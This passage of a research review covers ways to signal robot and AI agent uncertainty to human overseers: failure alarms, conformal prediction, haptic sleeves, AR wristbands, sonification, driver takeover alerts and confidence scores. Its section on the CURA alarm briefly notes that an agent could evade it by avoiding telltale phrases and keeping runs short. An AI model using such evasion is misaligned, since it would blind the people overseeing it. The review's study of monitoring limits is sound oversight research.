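At the 10% limit, the alarm went off in 6.6% of successful runs and 42.3% of failed ones, typically 31 steps before the end. In repeated tests on held-out runs, it caught 41% of failures. An alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34% at the same limit, so the extra signals helped modestly.

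The certificate covers only false alarms, and Kumar and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee that failures will be caught. It also holds only if future successful runs resemble those used to set the threshold. When they applied the same threshold to an agent with a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. A developer who upgrades an agent would therefore have to collect new successful runs and set the threshold again.

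A certified alarm can also lose credibility as the agent improves. In these tests, the alarm went off on about 30 failed runs and 19 successful ones, so roughly 61% of alarms were correct. If the agent failed on 5% of tasks instead of 20%, and the alarm's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 25% would be correct.

CURA can also miss failures that look like normal work. It caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications but none on media-player or document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently. It can't detect an agent that is carefully following a mistaken plan. The researchers make no claim about agents that try to evade it, since an agent could avoid the telltale phrases and keep its runs short.

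In a further test, a stronger AI model stepped in to correct the agent when an alarm went off. This happened on 38 of 70 tasks the agent had previously failed, and 23 of the 70 then succeeded. No people took part, so it isn't known whether a human overseer could use the warning equally well.

### When a robot should ask for help

A robot can ask for help when it is uncertain, so that no one has to watch it for trouble. One approach uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns probabilities into a set of plausible answers. Kumar and colleagues cite KnowNo, a 2023 system that applies this method to robot planning.

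Suppose a robot has been through 99 practice situations in which a person identified the right action. The designer ranks the probabilities the robot gave to those right actions, from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th as a cut-off. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with at least that probability. If new situations resemble the practice ones, the actions it keeps will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average.

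A robot putting away a mug might assign a probability of 60% to the left shelf, 30% to the right shelf and 10% to the sink. With a cut-off of 15%, both shelves stay in the set, so the robot asks which one to use. If only one action remained, it would go ahead without asking.

The method limits how often the right action is missing from the set, but not how often the robot asks questions. A robot whose probabilities poorly separate right actions from wrong ones can still meet the 90% target by asking about almost everything. Evaluations need to measure the burden on the person separately, as the share of situations that lead to a question. CURA instead limits false alarms, but not the number of missed failures.

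Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, base the decision on how the whole task might turn out. Their method, HULA, estimates the return (total reward) the robot can expect and how much that return could vary:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - (\mathbb{E}[R])^2$$

The variance is 100 if a robot has an even chance of scoring 10 or −10, and 0 if it is sure to score 0. HULA learns both averages in the formula during ordinary training, without an expert, and later asks for help whenever the variance reaches a threshold. A robot that is certain to fail also has a variance of 0, so HULA wouldn't ask for help even if an expert could rescue it.

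HULA measures the expert's burden by the number of calls. Singi and colleagues tested it in simple grid worlds with a simulated expert who was always right. They compared it with an agent that was penalized for each call and so learned when to ask, which required about 70,000 expert calls during training. The two performed similarly in a world full of traps. In a world with a risky shortcut, the penalized agent did better because it had learned to take the shortcut and ask for help there, while HULA took the longer route. Counting calls treats a one-second answer and a ten-minute rescue as the same amount of work. Simulating an expert who is never tired or distracted also makes every call look worthwhile.

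Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, have the robot choose what kind of help to request. The robot generates 50 possible continuations of its movement and estimates how much entropy would remain after each kind of help. It converts this to a certainty between 0 and 1, then multiplies by a weight that is lower for more demanding help. The weights below come from their user study, and the certainties are invented for illustration:

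| Type of help | Weight | Certainty with two clear routes | Score | Certainty with no clear routes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Choose between two routes | 0.954 | 0.95 | **0.91** | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Correct one direction of movement | 0.885 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Take full control | 0.862 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | **0.86** |

The robot asks the person to pick a route when there are two clear options, but hands over control when its possible movements point in many different directions. The method assumes that the person can resolve the uncertainty and that the uncertainty matters. If a robot has learned two equally good ways round a table, it may ask the person to choose when either would do.

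Ten people helped a robot arm fit a workpiece into a holder and drop it in the right bin, using both REALM and a simpler system that always asked them to take full control. Each time step spent correcting a movement counted as one point of burden, each time step in full control as five, and each choice between routes as one. REALM needed significantly less input and less time. NASA-TLX workload didn't differ significantly, but ten people are too few to rule out a real difference. Seven of the ten preferred REALM.

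The points measure how much of the robot a person controls and for how long, not mental effort. A choice between routes counts as one point even if the person has to stop other work, look at the scene and figure out what the robot is about to do. Waiting counts as zero, although participants had to watch coloured lights near the gripper to know when the robot needed help and what kind. Giving participants a second task while the robot worked on its own would show how much of their attention was free.

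## Touch and augmented reality for people who teach robots

A person can teach a robot arm by taking hold of it and guiding it through a task, which researchers call kinesthetic teaching. The arm records the movement and learns to repeat it, but the teacher can't see which parts it has learned. Suppose the task is to close a drawer, pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, and the robot has learned everything except the drawer. The teacher might repeat the whole task and spend most of the time on things the robot can already do, or see it handle the ball well and stop before it has learned to close the drawer.

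*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) describes two faults in people's teaching: they leave out some situations and give ambiguous demonstrations. In its experiment, visual feedback significantly improved teaching efficiency. Adding rules for choosing demonstrations hardly changed the median but made people's results less variable.

Visual feedback is awkward in kinesthetic teaching because the teacher has to look away from the robot arm to read a screen. The teacher's hands are already on the arm, so touch is an obvious alternative.

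### A sleeve that inflates where the robot is unsure

In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) wrapped an inflatable plastic sleeve around a section of a robot arm. Heat-sealed seams divide the sleeve into 2.5 cm squares, which keep it flexible and give it a texture people can explore with their fingers.

The robot first learns from a few demonstrations, using a method that measures how far separately trained models disagree. This gives an uncertainty score, *u*, for every position of the arm, from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). As the teacher moves the arm, the software looks up the score for its current position and sets the air pressure, *P*, in pounds per square inch (psi):

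$$P = 1 + 2u$$

The sleeve is therefore slack at 1 psi where the robot is certain, half-inflated at 2 psi where the score is 0.5, and firm at 3 psi where the robot is most uncertain. Inflating it from 1 to 3 psi takes 0.72 seconds, and deflating it back to 1 psi takes 0.18 seconds. If the teacher moves the arm at 20 cm a second, the arm travels about 14 cm into an uncertain stretch before the sleeve is fully inflated, so the start of the stretch is harder to locate than the end.

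To find out how small a pressure difference people can feel, the researchers mounted the sleeve on a pipe behind a curtain. Ten people felt two pressures in turn and picked the higher one. One was always 2 psi, and the other ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 psi. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers and defined the just noticeable difference (JND) as the gap at which people would be right 75% of the time:

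$$\text{JND} = \frac{\ln 3}{k}$$

Here *k* is the steepness of the curve. For everyone's answers combined, *k* was 4.678, which gives a JND of 0.235 psi. The average of the ten individual JNDs was 0.228 psi. Dividing this average by the reference pressure of 2 psi gives the Weber fraction, 11.4%.

If the Weber fraction is the same at every pressure, each noticeable step multiplies the pressure by 1.114. Ten such steps go from 1 psi to about 2.9, so the sleeve has about ten distinguishable levels. With the simple linear formula, people would notice a change of about 6 percentage points in the robot's uncertainty near 1 psi, but it would take a change of about 17 points near 3 psi, where the robot needs the most help.

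Ten levels is probably too many to rely on while teaching. The researchers measured the fraction only around 2 psi, and people still get one comparison in four wrong when the difference is just noticeable. In a follow-up with nine usable participants, the average fraction was 15.5%, which leaves seven or eight levels, and the least sensitive person would have had fewer than four. Participants also took 25 seconds to compare each pair, while a teacher feels one pressure at a time, on a moving arm, with nothing to compare it with.

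### Screen, table or arm

The teaching experiment was less demanding on people's sense of touch, because they only had to notice whether the robot was uncertain at the start or the end of a task. The researchers trained a robot on five expert demonstrations of each task but cut out either the first or the last segment. Ten people guided the arm through the whole task while receiving feedback, then gave a second demonstration of just the part they thought the robot was missing.

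Everyone did three tasks with each of three displays. One was a computer screen that gave the uncertainty as a percentage. Another was the inflatable display lying on the table beside them, and the third was the same kind of display wrapped around the arm. The results all concern the second demonstration:

| Measure | Wrapped display compared with screen | Wrapped display compared with table |
|---|---|---|
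| Teaching time | Shorter | Shorter |
| Share of the demonstration spent on the uncertain segment | No clear difference (p = 0.287) | Higher |
| Reduction in the robot's uncertainty | Larger | Larger |

All differences except the marked one were statistically significant. Participants also preferred the wrapped display and found it less distracting, though the study did not use a standard workload questionnaire.

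The table display did worse than the sleeve on all three measures, even though both used touch and the same pressures. This suggests that the sleeve's gains depended on its location as well as on touch. The table display most likely did worse because people had to take a hand off the robot to feel it. The displays also differed slightly in that the table had a single strip of the material, while the arm had a full sleeve.

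The experiment can't show whether touch is better than sight when both signals are on the arm. Testing that would require a visual display there, such as a strip of lights that changes colour with the robot's uncertainty. If the lights worked as well as the sleeve, designers could do without the air supply.

Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues (2021) first published the same experiment in *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. People found the uncertain segment about equally well with the sleeve and the screen, but the robot learned more with the sleeve. The earlier paper suggests this is because people using the screen often paused to read it, so the robot learned from demonstrations full of stops. Some participants also assumed that a robot would always know how to begin. One asked, "How can a robot be confused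 at the beginning?" A display may have to overcome such assumptions as well as be easy to feel.

The share of the demonstration spent on the uncertain segment doesn't show how much of that segment people covered. Someone who reteaches only five seconds of a ten-second segment still scores 100%. Short demonstrations could therefore be incomplete, though the larger drop in uncertainty suggests that these weren't. A drop in uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean better performance either, because a robot can become more certain after a clumsy demonstration. The researchers didn't report whether the retrained robots could do the tasks.

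### Several signals on one arm

With a single pressure, the teacher can feel where the robot is unsure but not what it is unsure about. To add this information, Valdivia and colleagues made narrow inflatable rings with separate air supplies and considered two layouts. The spread-out layout gives each signal its own place along the arm. The combined layout puts all three signals side by side and repeats the set at three places on the arm.

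In a test without a robot, ten people judged which of three signals had the highest pressure. They were right 96.3% of the time when the signals were spread over a metre and 92.7% when the signals were side by side, but the spread-out signals took longer to read (15.1 seconds versus 12.1).

The spread-out layout did better in the recognition test, but the combined layout was better for teaching. Twelve people guided a robot arm through a mock welding task in which the robot asked for help with its distance from the table's edge, its height or its angle. Their demonstrations improved significantly more with the combined layout, because the spread-out one forced them to keep moving their hands along the arm to check each signal. Eight of the 12 liked the combined layout best, four preferred a screen, and nobody chose the spread-out layout.

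Demonstrations improved about as much with the screen as with the combined layout, so the advantage of touch was mainly speed. The paper reports that the display significantly affected teaching time, but its test statistic, F(2,22) = 3.423, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.051, just above the usual cut-off.

An arm-mounted display also helps only people who hold the arm, so people who teach remotely need a cue where they are. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, compared hands-on guidance with a joystick and hand gestures. Their eight participants gave the shortest demonstrations and reported the lowest workload with hands-on guidance, although the joystick worked best for picking up a simple peg. The 12 participants in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) preferred hands-on teaching for controlling the robot but remote control for collecting data on a large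 scale.

### Augmented reality with a haptic wristband

Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, designed such a cue for people steering a robot arm with a joystick. The robot has a list of possible goals, such as the top and bottom shelves, and updates the probability of each as the person steers. The robot also helps steer, and its input has 40% of the weight.

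An augmented reality headset draws a path to each possible goal over the person's view of the room. Paths to unlikely goals fade, and the path to a likely goal turns from grey to bright orange. These paths only help someone who is looking at the robot, so the system also has a wristband that squeezes and vibrates to draw the person's attention back.

The system doesn't use the wristband every time it is uncertain. It first calculates how much worse the robot's own next move would be than the best move for each possible goal:

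$$C(s) = \sum_{g} b(g)\left[Q_g(s, a_g) - Q_g(s, a_r)\right]$$

Here *b(g)* is the probability of goal *g*, *a_g* is the best move for that goal, and *a_r* is the robot's move. *Q* is the value of a move, which in this study was minus the squared distance remaining to the goal. The wristband activates when *C* passes a threshold.

Suppose the shelves are 40 cm apart, both are equally likely, and the robot moves 10 cm at a time towards the point midway between them. When the shelves are a metre away, *C* is about 40, because heading for the middle is nearly as good as heading for either shelf. At 20 cm, *C* is about 166. The robot's uncertainty hasn't changed, but a wrong move now matters more. An alarm based on entropy alone would have gone off at the start, when the person didn't need to intervene.

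The system then picks the vibration pattern that should lead to the most informative response. When the robot is uncertain which shelf to use, the top and bottom of the wristband vibrate to prompt the person to steer up or down.

Ten people tried four versions: a screen that showed the probabilities and printed alerts, the headset alone, the wristband alone, and both together. While teaching, they played a game that involved following a moving target with a mouse. Their game scores were significantly higher in both versions with the wristband, presumably because they didn't have to keep checking the robot. They spent the least time steering when they used the headset and wristband together.

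The headset alone didn't significantly reduce steering time compared with the screen. But the screen had an advantage here because it also showed the game, so people could see the robot's alerts without looking away. The result is therefore weak evidence that moving a visual display closer to the robot achieves little.

Mullen and colleagues also report higher teaching efficiency with the combined version. They calculated efficiency by dividing the robot's final confidence in the right goal by the time spent steering, so stopping too soon can raise the score. Reaching 90% confidence in ten seconds scores 0.09 per second, while reaching only 60% in five seconds scores 0.12. The result is therefore better evidence that people taught quickly than that the robot learned the goal better.

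Several participants disliked wearing the headset. The researchers suggest that a screen combined with the wristband might work as well, but they didn't test it.

### When location and type of cue change together

Habibian, Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, surveyed this research and added an experiment. They recommend matching the information to the display. A screen can show details such as a planned path, while touch suits simple messages such as "unsure here".

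In one experiment, 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by correcting it as it worked. In the first condition, the robot's movement was their only feedback. In the second, a screen showed where the robot planned to reach, with green spheres where it was confident and red ones where it wasn't. In the third, a headset displayed markers in the actual workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed when the robot approached a point it was unsure about.

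In 35% of trials, people who only watched the robot misread which chair leg it was working on and corrected the wrong part of the task. This never happened with either display. The robot's remaining error, measured as its distance from the correct positions, was lowest with the headset and wristband.

The comparison with the screen doesn't separate the effect of the headset, which moved the information into the workspace, from that of the wristband, which added touch. Markers in the workspace may have been enough on their own to help people place a chair leg accurately. Testing the headset alone and the screen with the wristband would show how much each device contributed.

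Although the headset improved teaching, participants rated the screen highest, and several complained that the headset was heavy and uncomfortable. They trusted the robot significantly more with the screen than with no display, but neither the headset nor the wristband made a significant difference.

A Virginia Tech laboratory took part in the sleeve, wristband and chair studies, and each teaching experiment had only 10 or 12 participants. Repeating these experiments with other researchers and robots would be more informative than another small study by the same group.

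### Showing the robot's next move

Both displays in the chair experiment showed the robot's planned destination as well as its uncertainty, and the destination alone may have prevented people from misreading it. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested such a cue. When a teacher picks up an object to show where it belongs, the robot turns towards the bin it predicts the teacher will choose. A wrong prediction shows the teacher what to explain next. The robot turns more slowly when it is less confident.

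The researchers first tried this online, with 87 people teaching an animated character to sort objects arranged in two rings. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. The effect of the feedback depended on what the character was getting wrong:

| The learner's starting point | Effect of feedback on what it learned |
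|---|---|
| No preference for any rule | No clear difference |
| Strong expectation that objects go in the nearest bin | Better |
| No ability to take shape into account | Worse |

In the second case, people noticed the mistakes and gave more examples from the outer ring. They did the same in the third case, but no number of examples could teach the character about shape, and the extra ones probably distorted what it could learn. The feedback still helped people understand more accurately what the character couldn't do. An uncertainty cue could create the same problem if it kept prompting people for demonstrations that the robot couldn't use.

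Seventeen people then taught a real robot that signalled its prediction by turning its head. The researchers deliberately didn't explain the signal, and only nine people understood it. Others thought the robot was watching where the object came from, or nodding. The robot learned significantly more with feedback only when its teacher had understood the signal. The speed of the head turn was meant to show how confident the robot was, but almost nobody noticed that it varied.

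Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The nine who understood may also just have been more attentive teachers. Telling a randomly chosen half of the participants what the gaze meant would be a better test, and a designer could easily add a sentence of explanation.

### Newer systems

Several recent systems use similar hardware to show what a robot can physically do, rather than what it has learned. They let people record demonstrations with their own hands or a hand-held gripper, with no robot present, so a person may move too fast for the robot or reach somewhere it can't. *ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with an augmented reality headset and haptic warnings. According to *FeasibleCap* (2026), the headset shows a virtual robot and the system vibrates near the robot's joint or speed limits, which raised the success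 rate by over 40% when robots replayed the demonstrations.

A teacher can't use this kind of warning to decide when to stop, because a feasible demonstration may still repeat something the robot has already learned. Some of these studies test visual and haptic cues separately, which makes them useful for comparing the two. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), robots learned best from people who had both visual and haptic feedback. Visual feedback alone worked better than haptic feedback alone for inserting a peg, while haptic feedback worked better for tracing a circle, where people had to control their speed. Participants tended to prefer haptic feedback in both tasks, so their preference didn't reliably predict which cue would train the robot better.

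Guidance can also slow people down. *RUMI* (2026), a hand-held system with a projected robot, reports that people moved more slowly on average with the projection and suggests that they were waiting for the virtual arm to catch up. The comparison covered only 100 demonstrations, with each person giving 10 with the projection and 10 without, so it had five participants.

If people learned from the guidance, they might need the equipment only during training, but the evidence is mixed. In *ARMADA* (2024), demonstrations almost never succeeded when replayed before people saw a live image of the robot. After the image was removed, demonstrations were still better than at first, though not as good as with it. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), a score for teaching quality improved novices' demonstrations, but little of the improvement lasted after the score was removed.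 Teachers can memorise a robot's physical limits because these stay the same, but they would probably need cues about its uncertainty for as long as they teach, because that uncertainty changes with every demonstration.

Guidance can also come before or after a demonstration. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) shows it after each demonstration, on the grounds that earlier feedback could disrupt the movement and that the teacher would have forgotten the details by the time later feedback came. In *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks* (2023), before the person starts, a virtual reality display names the steps the robot is missing. Five people tried it, and their guided demonstrations took 61% less time on average than demonstrating the whole task. Much of that saving came from having less to demonstrate, and it depends on the robot correctly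 identifying the missing steps.

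## Sound, vibration and light for people who monitor automation

People who monitor automation are often looking at something else. The driver of a car that steers itself may be reading a message, and someone supervising four robots can watch only one at a time. A sound or vibration can alert them wherever they are looking, and a light can catch their attention from the edge of their vision.

Many of these signals are warnings about hazards, such as strong wind near a drone, or demands to take control at once, rather than cues that the AI is uncertain. Good results with these signals don't show that uncertainty cues would work as well. A driver who feels a demand to take over knows what to do, but an overseer who learns that an AI is unsure still has to find out whether it has made a mistake.

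### Why a second sense might help

According to multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed, two tasks interfere less when they draw on different mental resources. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis on vibration cues for drivers, describes four ways in which the theory divides these resources:

| Division | Two tasks that should interfere less |
|---|---|
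| Perceiving and thinking, or responding | Reading a log and pressing a familiar key |
| Words, or space | Listening to a caller and steering round an obstacle |
| Sight, hearing or touch | Reading a log and feeling a vibration |
| Central vision, or the wider visual field | Reading a dial and noticing a light to one side |

Two tasks can interfere with each other even when they use different senses. Pandey gives the example of reading a book while listening to the news, which is hard because both tasks use language. By the same reasoning, a spoken warning would disturb someone reading an agent trace more than a tone would. But the spoken warning could name the doubtful step, which a simple tone can't.

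Adding a cue for a second sense can also help simply by giving people another chance to notice. If someone has a 60% chance of noticing a light within one second and an independent 60% chance of noticing a vibration in that time, they have an 84% chance of noticing at least one. Faster responses to a combined cue are therefore weak evidence that sight and touch draw on separate resources.

Pandey tested the theory with people who played the game *Fruit Ninja* while a simulated car drove itself. Some of them felt vibration patterns that described road and traffic conditions, not the car's uncertainty. They answered more questions about the traffic correctly and looked up at the road less often than people without the vibrations. They also seemed to play the game equally well and didn't find the vibrations disruptive.

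The comparison group got no cues, so the experiment can't show that touch works better than a sound or a message on the game's screen. Looking up less often is a mixed result, because the driver then depends more on the cues being right.

### Background signals and interrupting alerts

A background signal runs continuously and changes with whatever it measures, as an engine's pitch rises with its speed. An alert starts only when something crosses a threshold. A background signal lets people follow gradual changes and needs no threshold, but it constantly occupies their hearing or touch, and they may stop noticing it. An alert doesn't demand attention until it goes off, but then it interrupts people, so false alarms matter more.

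Other sounds can mask either kind of signal. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) mentions music, phone conversations and road noise, and adds that drivers may switch off alarms that annoy them. Pandey cites an experiment in which people found a vibrating seat less annoying than a sound. In another, warnings that engaged more senses seemed more urgent but also more annoying, so designers can't simply keep adding senses to make sure everyone notices.

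In *The Ballad of the Bots*, Simmons, Bremner and colleagues (2024) designed sonification, which maps data to non-speech sound, for someone supervising four simulated robots in a nuclear facility. The sounds conveyed the levels of radiation, heat and flammable gas around each robot. They were congested and stressful when all four robots played their readings at once.

The researchers therefore combined background signals with alerts. The supervisor could select one robot and hear its readings continuously. The other robots made a short sound when they first met a hazard and sounded an alarm when they were in danger. With three hazards and four robots, up to 12 alarms could go off together, so the software synchronised them. It also turned down other sounds during an alarm, so that the alarm stood out without being louder.

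Fifty people tried the system in virtual reality. Half heard sounds that imitated familiar things, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter for radiation and a rush of air for gas. The other half heard sounds based on mappings common in earlier research, such as a higher pitch for more radiation and faster pulses of noise for more gas.

Neither set of sounds was consistently better. People found the Geiger clicks easier to identify than the changing pitch (average ratings of 4.7 and 3.9 out of 5). For gas, the pulsing noise was rated higher than the rush of air (4.5 and 3.1). Mental demand was higher with the familiar sounds (69 out of 100, compared with 54), although overall workload didn't differ significantly. Familiarity probably helps only when listeners already associate the sound with the hazard, as many people do with a Geiger counter.

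Six of the 15 people who wrote comments about the conventional sounds said they had trouble telling them apart, while none of the 15 who commented on the familiar sounds did. So a set of sounds can work well when played one at a time but fail when several play together. Annoyance was a problem with both sets. After a session of at most 20 minutes, 58% of one group and 77% of the other disagreed that they would be happy to hear the sounds all day at work.

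The experiment can't show that sound improves supervision, because every participant worked with sound. The researchers had also planned to record how accurately people labelled hazardous objects, but dropped this after pilot participants interpreted the instructions in different ways. A separate online test did measure accuracy, by having people listen to one sound at a time and mark where the hazard peaked. Their errors were significantly larger with the rush of air than with the Geiger clicks, so the choice of sound affects how well people can follow a changing level. It would probably also affect how well they could follow an AI's uncertainty.

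### Showing drivers how close the automation is to its limits

*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing an uncertainty cue. The simulated car could steer and control its speed, but sharp bends, missing road markings, thick fog and hard braking could make it hand back some or all of the driving. A cloud on the dashboard turned yellow as the car approached one of these limits, then grew and turned red just before the car reached it. An icon and a short message explained why.

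Drivers could learn that the automation might soon stop working only from the cloud and its message. The sounds and vibrations signaled that control was passing between the car and the driver. Two descending notes meant that the driver had to steer, and three meant that the driver had to control the speed as well. The steering wheel was stiffer while the car was steering and jerked three times when the car stopped steering.

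Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used the simulator in three weekly sessions. Half had the full interface, and half had a basic dashboard that showed only which functions were on. Everyone first read a tutorial about the car's limits. The table shows how the full interface compared with the basic one in each situation:

| Situation | Length of warning | Looked at the dashboard more beforehand | Knew more about the car's limits | Drove better after the handover |
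|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bends | 20 seconds | Yes | Yes | No clear difference |
| Traffic jams | 8 seconds | No clear difference | Yes | No clear difference |
| Missing road markings | 3 seconds | Yes | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Fog | 3 seconds | No clear difference | No clear difference | Yes |

Drivers with the full interface drove better only in fog, staying about 30 cm from the centre of the lane, compared with 43 cm for the other group. In fog, they didn't look at the dashboard more than the other group or learn more about the car. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that the drivers saw the cloud grow from the corner of their eye and reacted without reading the message. The sounds and vibrations could explain the result equally well, because the basic dashboard had neither at the handover. The experiment tested all the cues together, so it can't separate their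 effects.

The sounds began only when the automation had already reached its limit, too late to help drivers prepare, which may also have limited the benefit elsewhere. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, a continuous sound gave drivers more time before a possible collision.

The researchers also wanted to improve mode awareness, which means knowing what the automation is doing and what it can do. Their questionnaire gave 10 points for a fully correct answer. When asked whether the car could always brake enough to match the vehicle in front, drivers with the full interface averaged 3.8 points and the others averaged 2.0. The difference was significant, but both averages were below half marks.

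Trust rose by a median of one point out of ten with the full interface and didn't rise with the basic one. Whether this increase is good depends on the conditions in which people trusted the car more, which a single trust rating doesn't measure. A driver who trusts the car more on a clear motorway and less in fog has become better calibrated, while one who trusts it more everywhere may respond too late.

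Workload was higher with the full interface, at 36 out of 100 compared with 27 for the other group (converted from the researchers' totals). It fell with practice in both groups. The extra work could be useful if it kept drivers alert, but the evidence for that is limited, because drivers with the full interface drove better in only one of four situations.

### Feeling the wind around a drone

A background vibration can convey direction as well as strength. *Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised a simulated drone flying itself around Manhattan. They wore a vest that vibrated on the side the wind was coming from, and more strongly as the wind rose. The vibration conveyed a hazard, since the wind could push the drone off course, but not how confident the drone's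 software was.

Thirty people, mostly engineering students, tried four versions in random order and pressed a button whenever they thought the wind had changed. The researchers call this belief updating, because each press marks when someone revises their view of the wind.

| Feedback | Average reaction time | Average share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of wind readings | 3.23 seconds | 17% |
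| Panel and graphics showing the wind | 2.61 seconds | 24% |
| Vest without the panel | 1.67 seconds | 22% |
| Panel, graphics and vest | 1.08 seconds | 43% |

Participants reacted significantly faster with the combination than with either the panel or the vest alone. No other difference in reaction time was significant, although the paper's discussion treats the vest as significantly faster than the graphics.

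Only the combination was clearly more accurate than chance. The software counted a report as correct if it came within four seconds after a change, and the wind changed about every 20 seconds, so someone pressing the button at random would be right about 20% of the time.

The scoring may also have been unfair to participants because it compared their reports with wind changes over the whole city, while the drone met different winds as it flew between buildings. Someone who felt the vest shift as the drone rounded a corner and correctly reported it could have been marked wrong. Scoring reports against the wind at the drone's position would show whether people were guessing.

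The two measures of workload gave conflicting results for the vest. On the NASA-TLX, people reported less mental demand with the vest alone than with the panel. But a workload index based on pupil size, eye movements and blinking was higher with the vest alone than with any other version. Sun and colleagues conclude that people were working hard to decode the vibrations without realising it. However, people's eyes may have moved differently because the vest-only version had no panel to read.

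The combination scored lower than the panel on all six NASA-TLX scales, while the eye-based index showed no clear difference. This suggests that vibration can add information without adding much work, at least when people can also see what it means.

Sun and colleagues point out that they didn't test the vest with the ordinary panel. Testing that combination would show whether people need the special graphics or just something on screen to explain the vibration. Longer sessions would also be useful, because the vest vibrated whenever there was wind, and people might get used to it or tired of it.

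### Demands to take control

When a demand is urgent, the main question is how much information the signal should give. Chu and colleagues studied this with 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself until roadworks blocked its lane. The driver then had to brake and steer into a neighbouring lane. Every cue signalled the driver to take control, using a picture, seat vibrations or both.

The demand also varied in content. A simple alarm was a red circle or a vibration in the middle of the seat. An instruction used an arrow or a moving vibration to show which way to steer. An informative signal showed which side another car was approaching from.

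People started to steer after an average of 2.13 seconds when the signal combined a picture with vibration, 2.50 seconds with the picture alone and 2.55 seconds with vibration alone. At 60 miles per hour, the difference between the combined signal and the picture alone is about 10 metres of travel. The simple alarm produced the fastest first reactions. Instructions worked badly when they came only as vibrations. People then took an average of 2.94 seconds to start steering, probably because they had to work out what an unfamiliar pattern meant.

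Touch and sound have a practical limit. People can learn that a buzz means "look", but they need more time or training to learn that one buzz means "left" and another means "right". They would have the same difficulty with vibrations that signalled several levels of an AI's uncertainty, especially if each level called for a different response.

Speed also had a drawback. With both senses, the simple alarm led to the most abrupt manoeuvres, with a peak acceleration of 9.1 metres per second squared. The informative version averaged 7.6. The sudden signal might have startled people, but the researchers didn't measure startle. Alternatively, people who got the informative alarm may have planned a smoother turn because they knew where the other car was.

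The researchers wanted to know whether these signals would suit drivers with hearing loss, who can't rely on an alarm sound. Half the participants wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise. Their results didn't differ significantly from the other group's on any measure. That isn't surprising, because none of the signals used sound. A study with 20 people per group could also easily miss a small difference, and people who have lived with hearing loss for years may scan the road differently from people who had their hearing blocked temporarily.

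All the demands in this study were justified, so people never had to decide whether to believe one. Overseers do have to make that decision about an uncertainty cue, and a fast response may even do harm if they interrupt good work before checking.

### Designing a sound that means "unsure"

People may not hear uncertainty in a tone designed to convey it. In *Sounds Uncertain*, Dutt, Vriend and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people without professional training in sound to design sounds for a chart of past and predicted temperatures in Germany. The participants used sliders to make one sound that felt neutral, for the past, and one that felt uncertain, for the forecast. They talked through their choices as they worked.

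The uncertain sounds fell into two groups. Some were wavy, usually in volume, and participants sometimes made the waves stronger or faster for less certain forecasts. Ten of the 21 were ominous, often low-pitched, and reminded people of horror films or approaching footsteps. The neutral sounds were mostly plain and steady, though a few people preferred something soothing.

White noise struck one participant as a "fog of uncertainty", while another found it comforting, like rain. Some thought the wobble was comical. Several said the noise shouldn't increase with uncertainty, partly because it would become unpleasant. White noise might therefore work better for signalling that there is some uncertainty than for showing how much.

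The wavy sounds look more promising than the ominous ones for an AI system. An ominous sound suggests danger, but a robot can be unsure about something harmless, such as which shelf a mug belongs on. If it played the same ominous sound for a mug as for a knife, people might panic at first and ignore it later. A wavy sound can change gradually with uncertainty and is less suggestive of fear.

That is a guess, and Dutt and colleagues describe their own findings as generating hypotheses. Their participants designed sounds for a chart and had no AI to supervise or mistakes to catch, so the study didn't test oversight. A first test could play the sounds to new listeners without explanation and ask which source seems less certain. Sounds that listeners interpret correctly could then be tested with overseers who have a second task, when sound should be most useful.

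None of these studies used sound to show that a language model was unsure of its answer, and results from driving may not carry over. A tone that plays when an answer appears can't show which sentence is doubtful, and a reader who returns to the answer later won't hear it again. Sound seems better suited to an agent that works while its overseer does something else, because a tone can alert the overseer when the agent reaches a doubtful step. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the agent's work and counting how many of them people stop when given a tone, a mark on the screen, both or neither.

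## Confidence scores and highlighted text

A confidence score appears next to the AI's answer and, unlike a tone, stays on the screen. Highlighting can mark the doubtful words in the answer. Designers use both to help people decide when to follow the AI and when to rely on their own judgment.

Suppose a fact-checker is right about 70% of claims, whatever the subject, while an AI is right about 95% of the claims in one half of the set and 55% in the other.

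| What the fact-checker does | First half | Second half | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always follows the AI | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Follows the AI only on the first half | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

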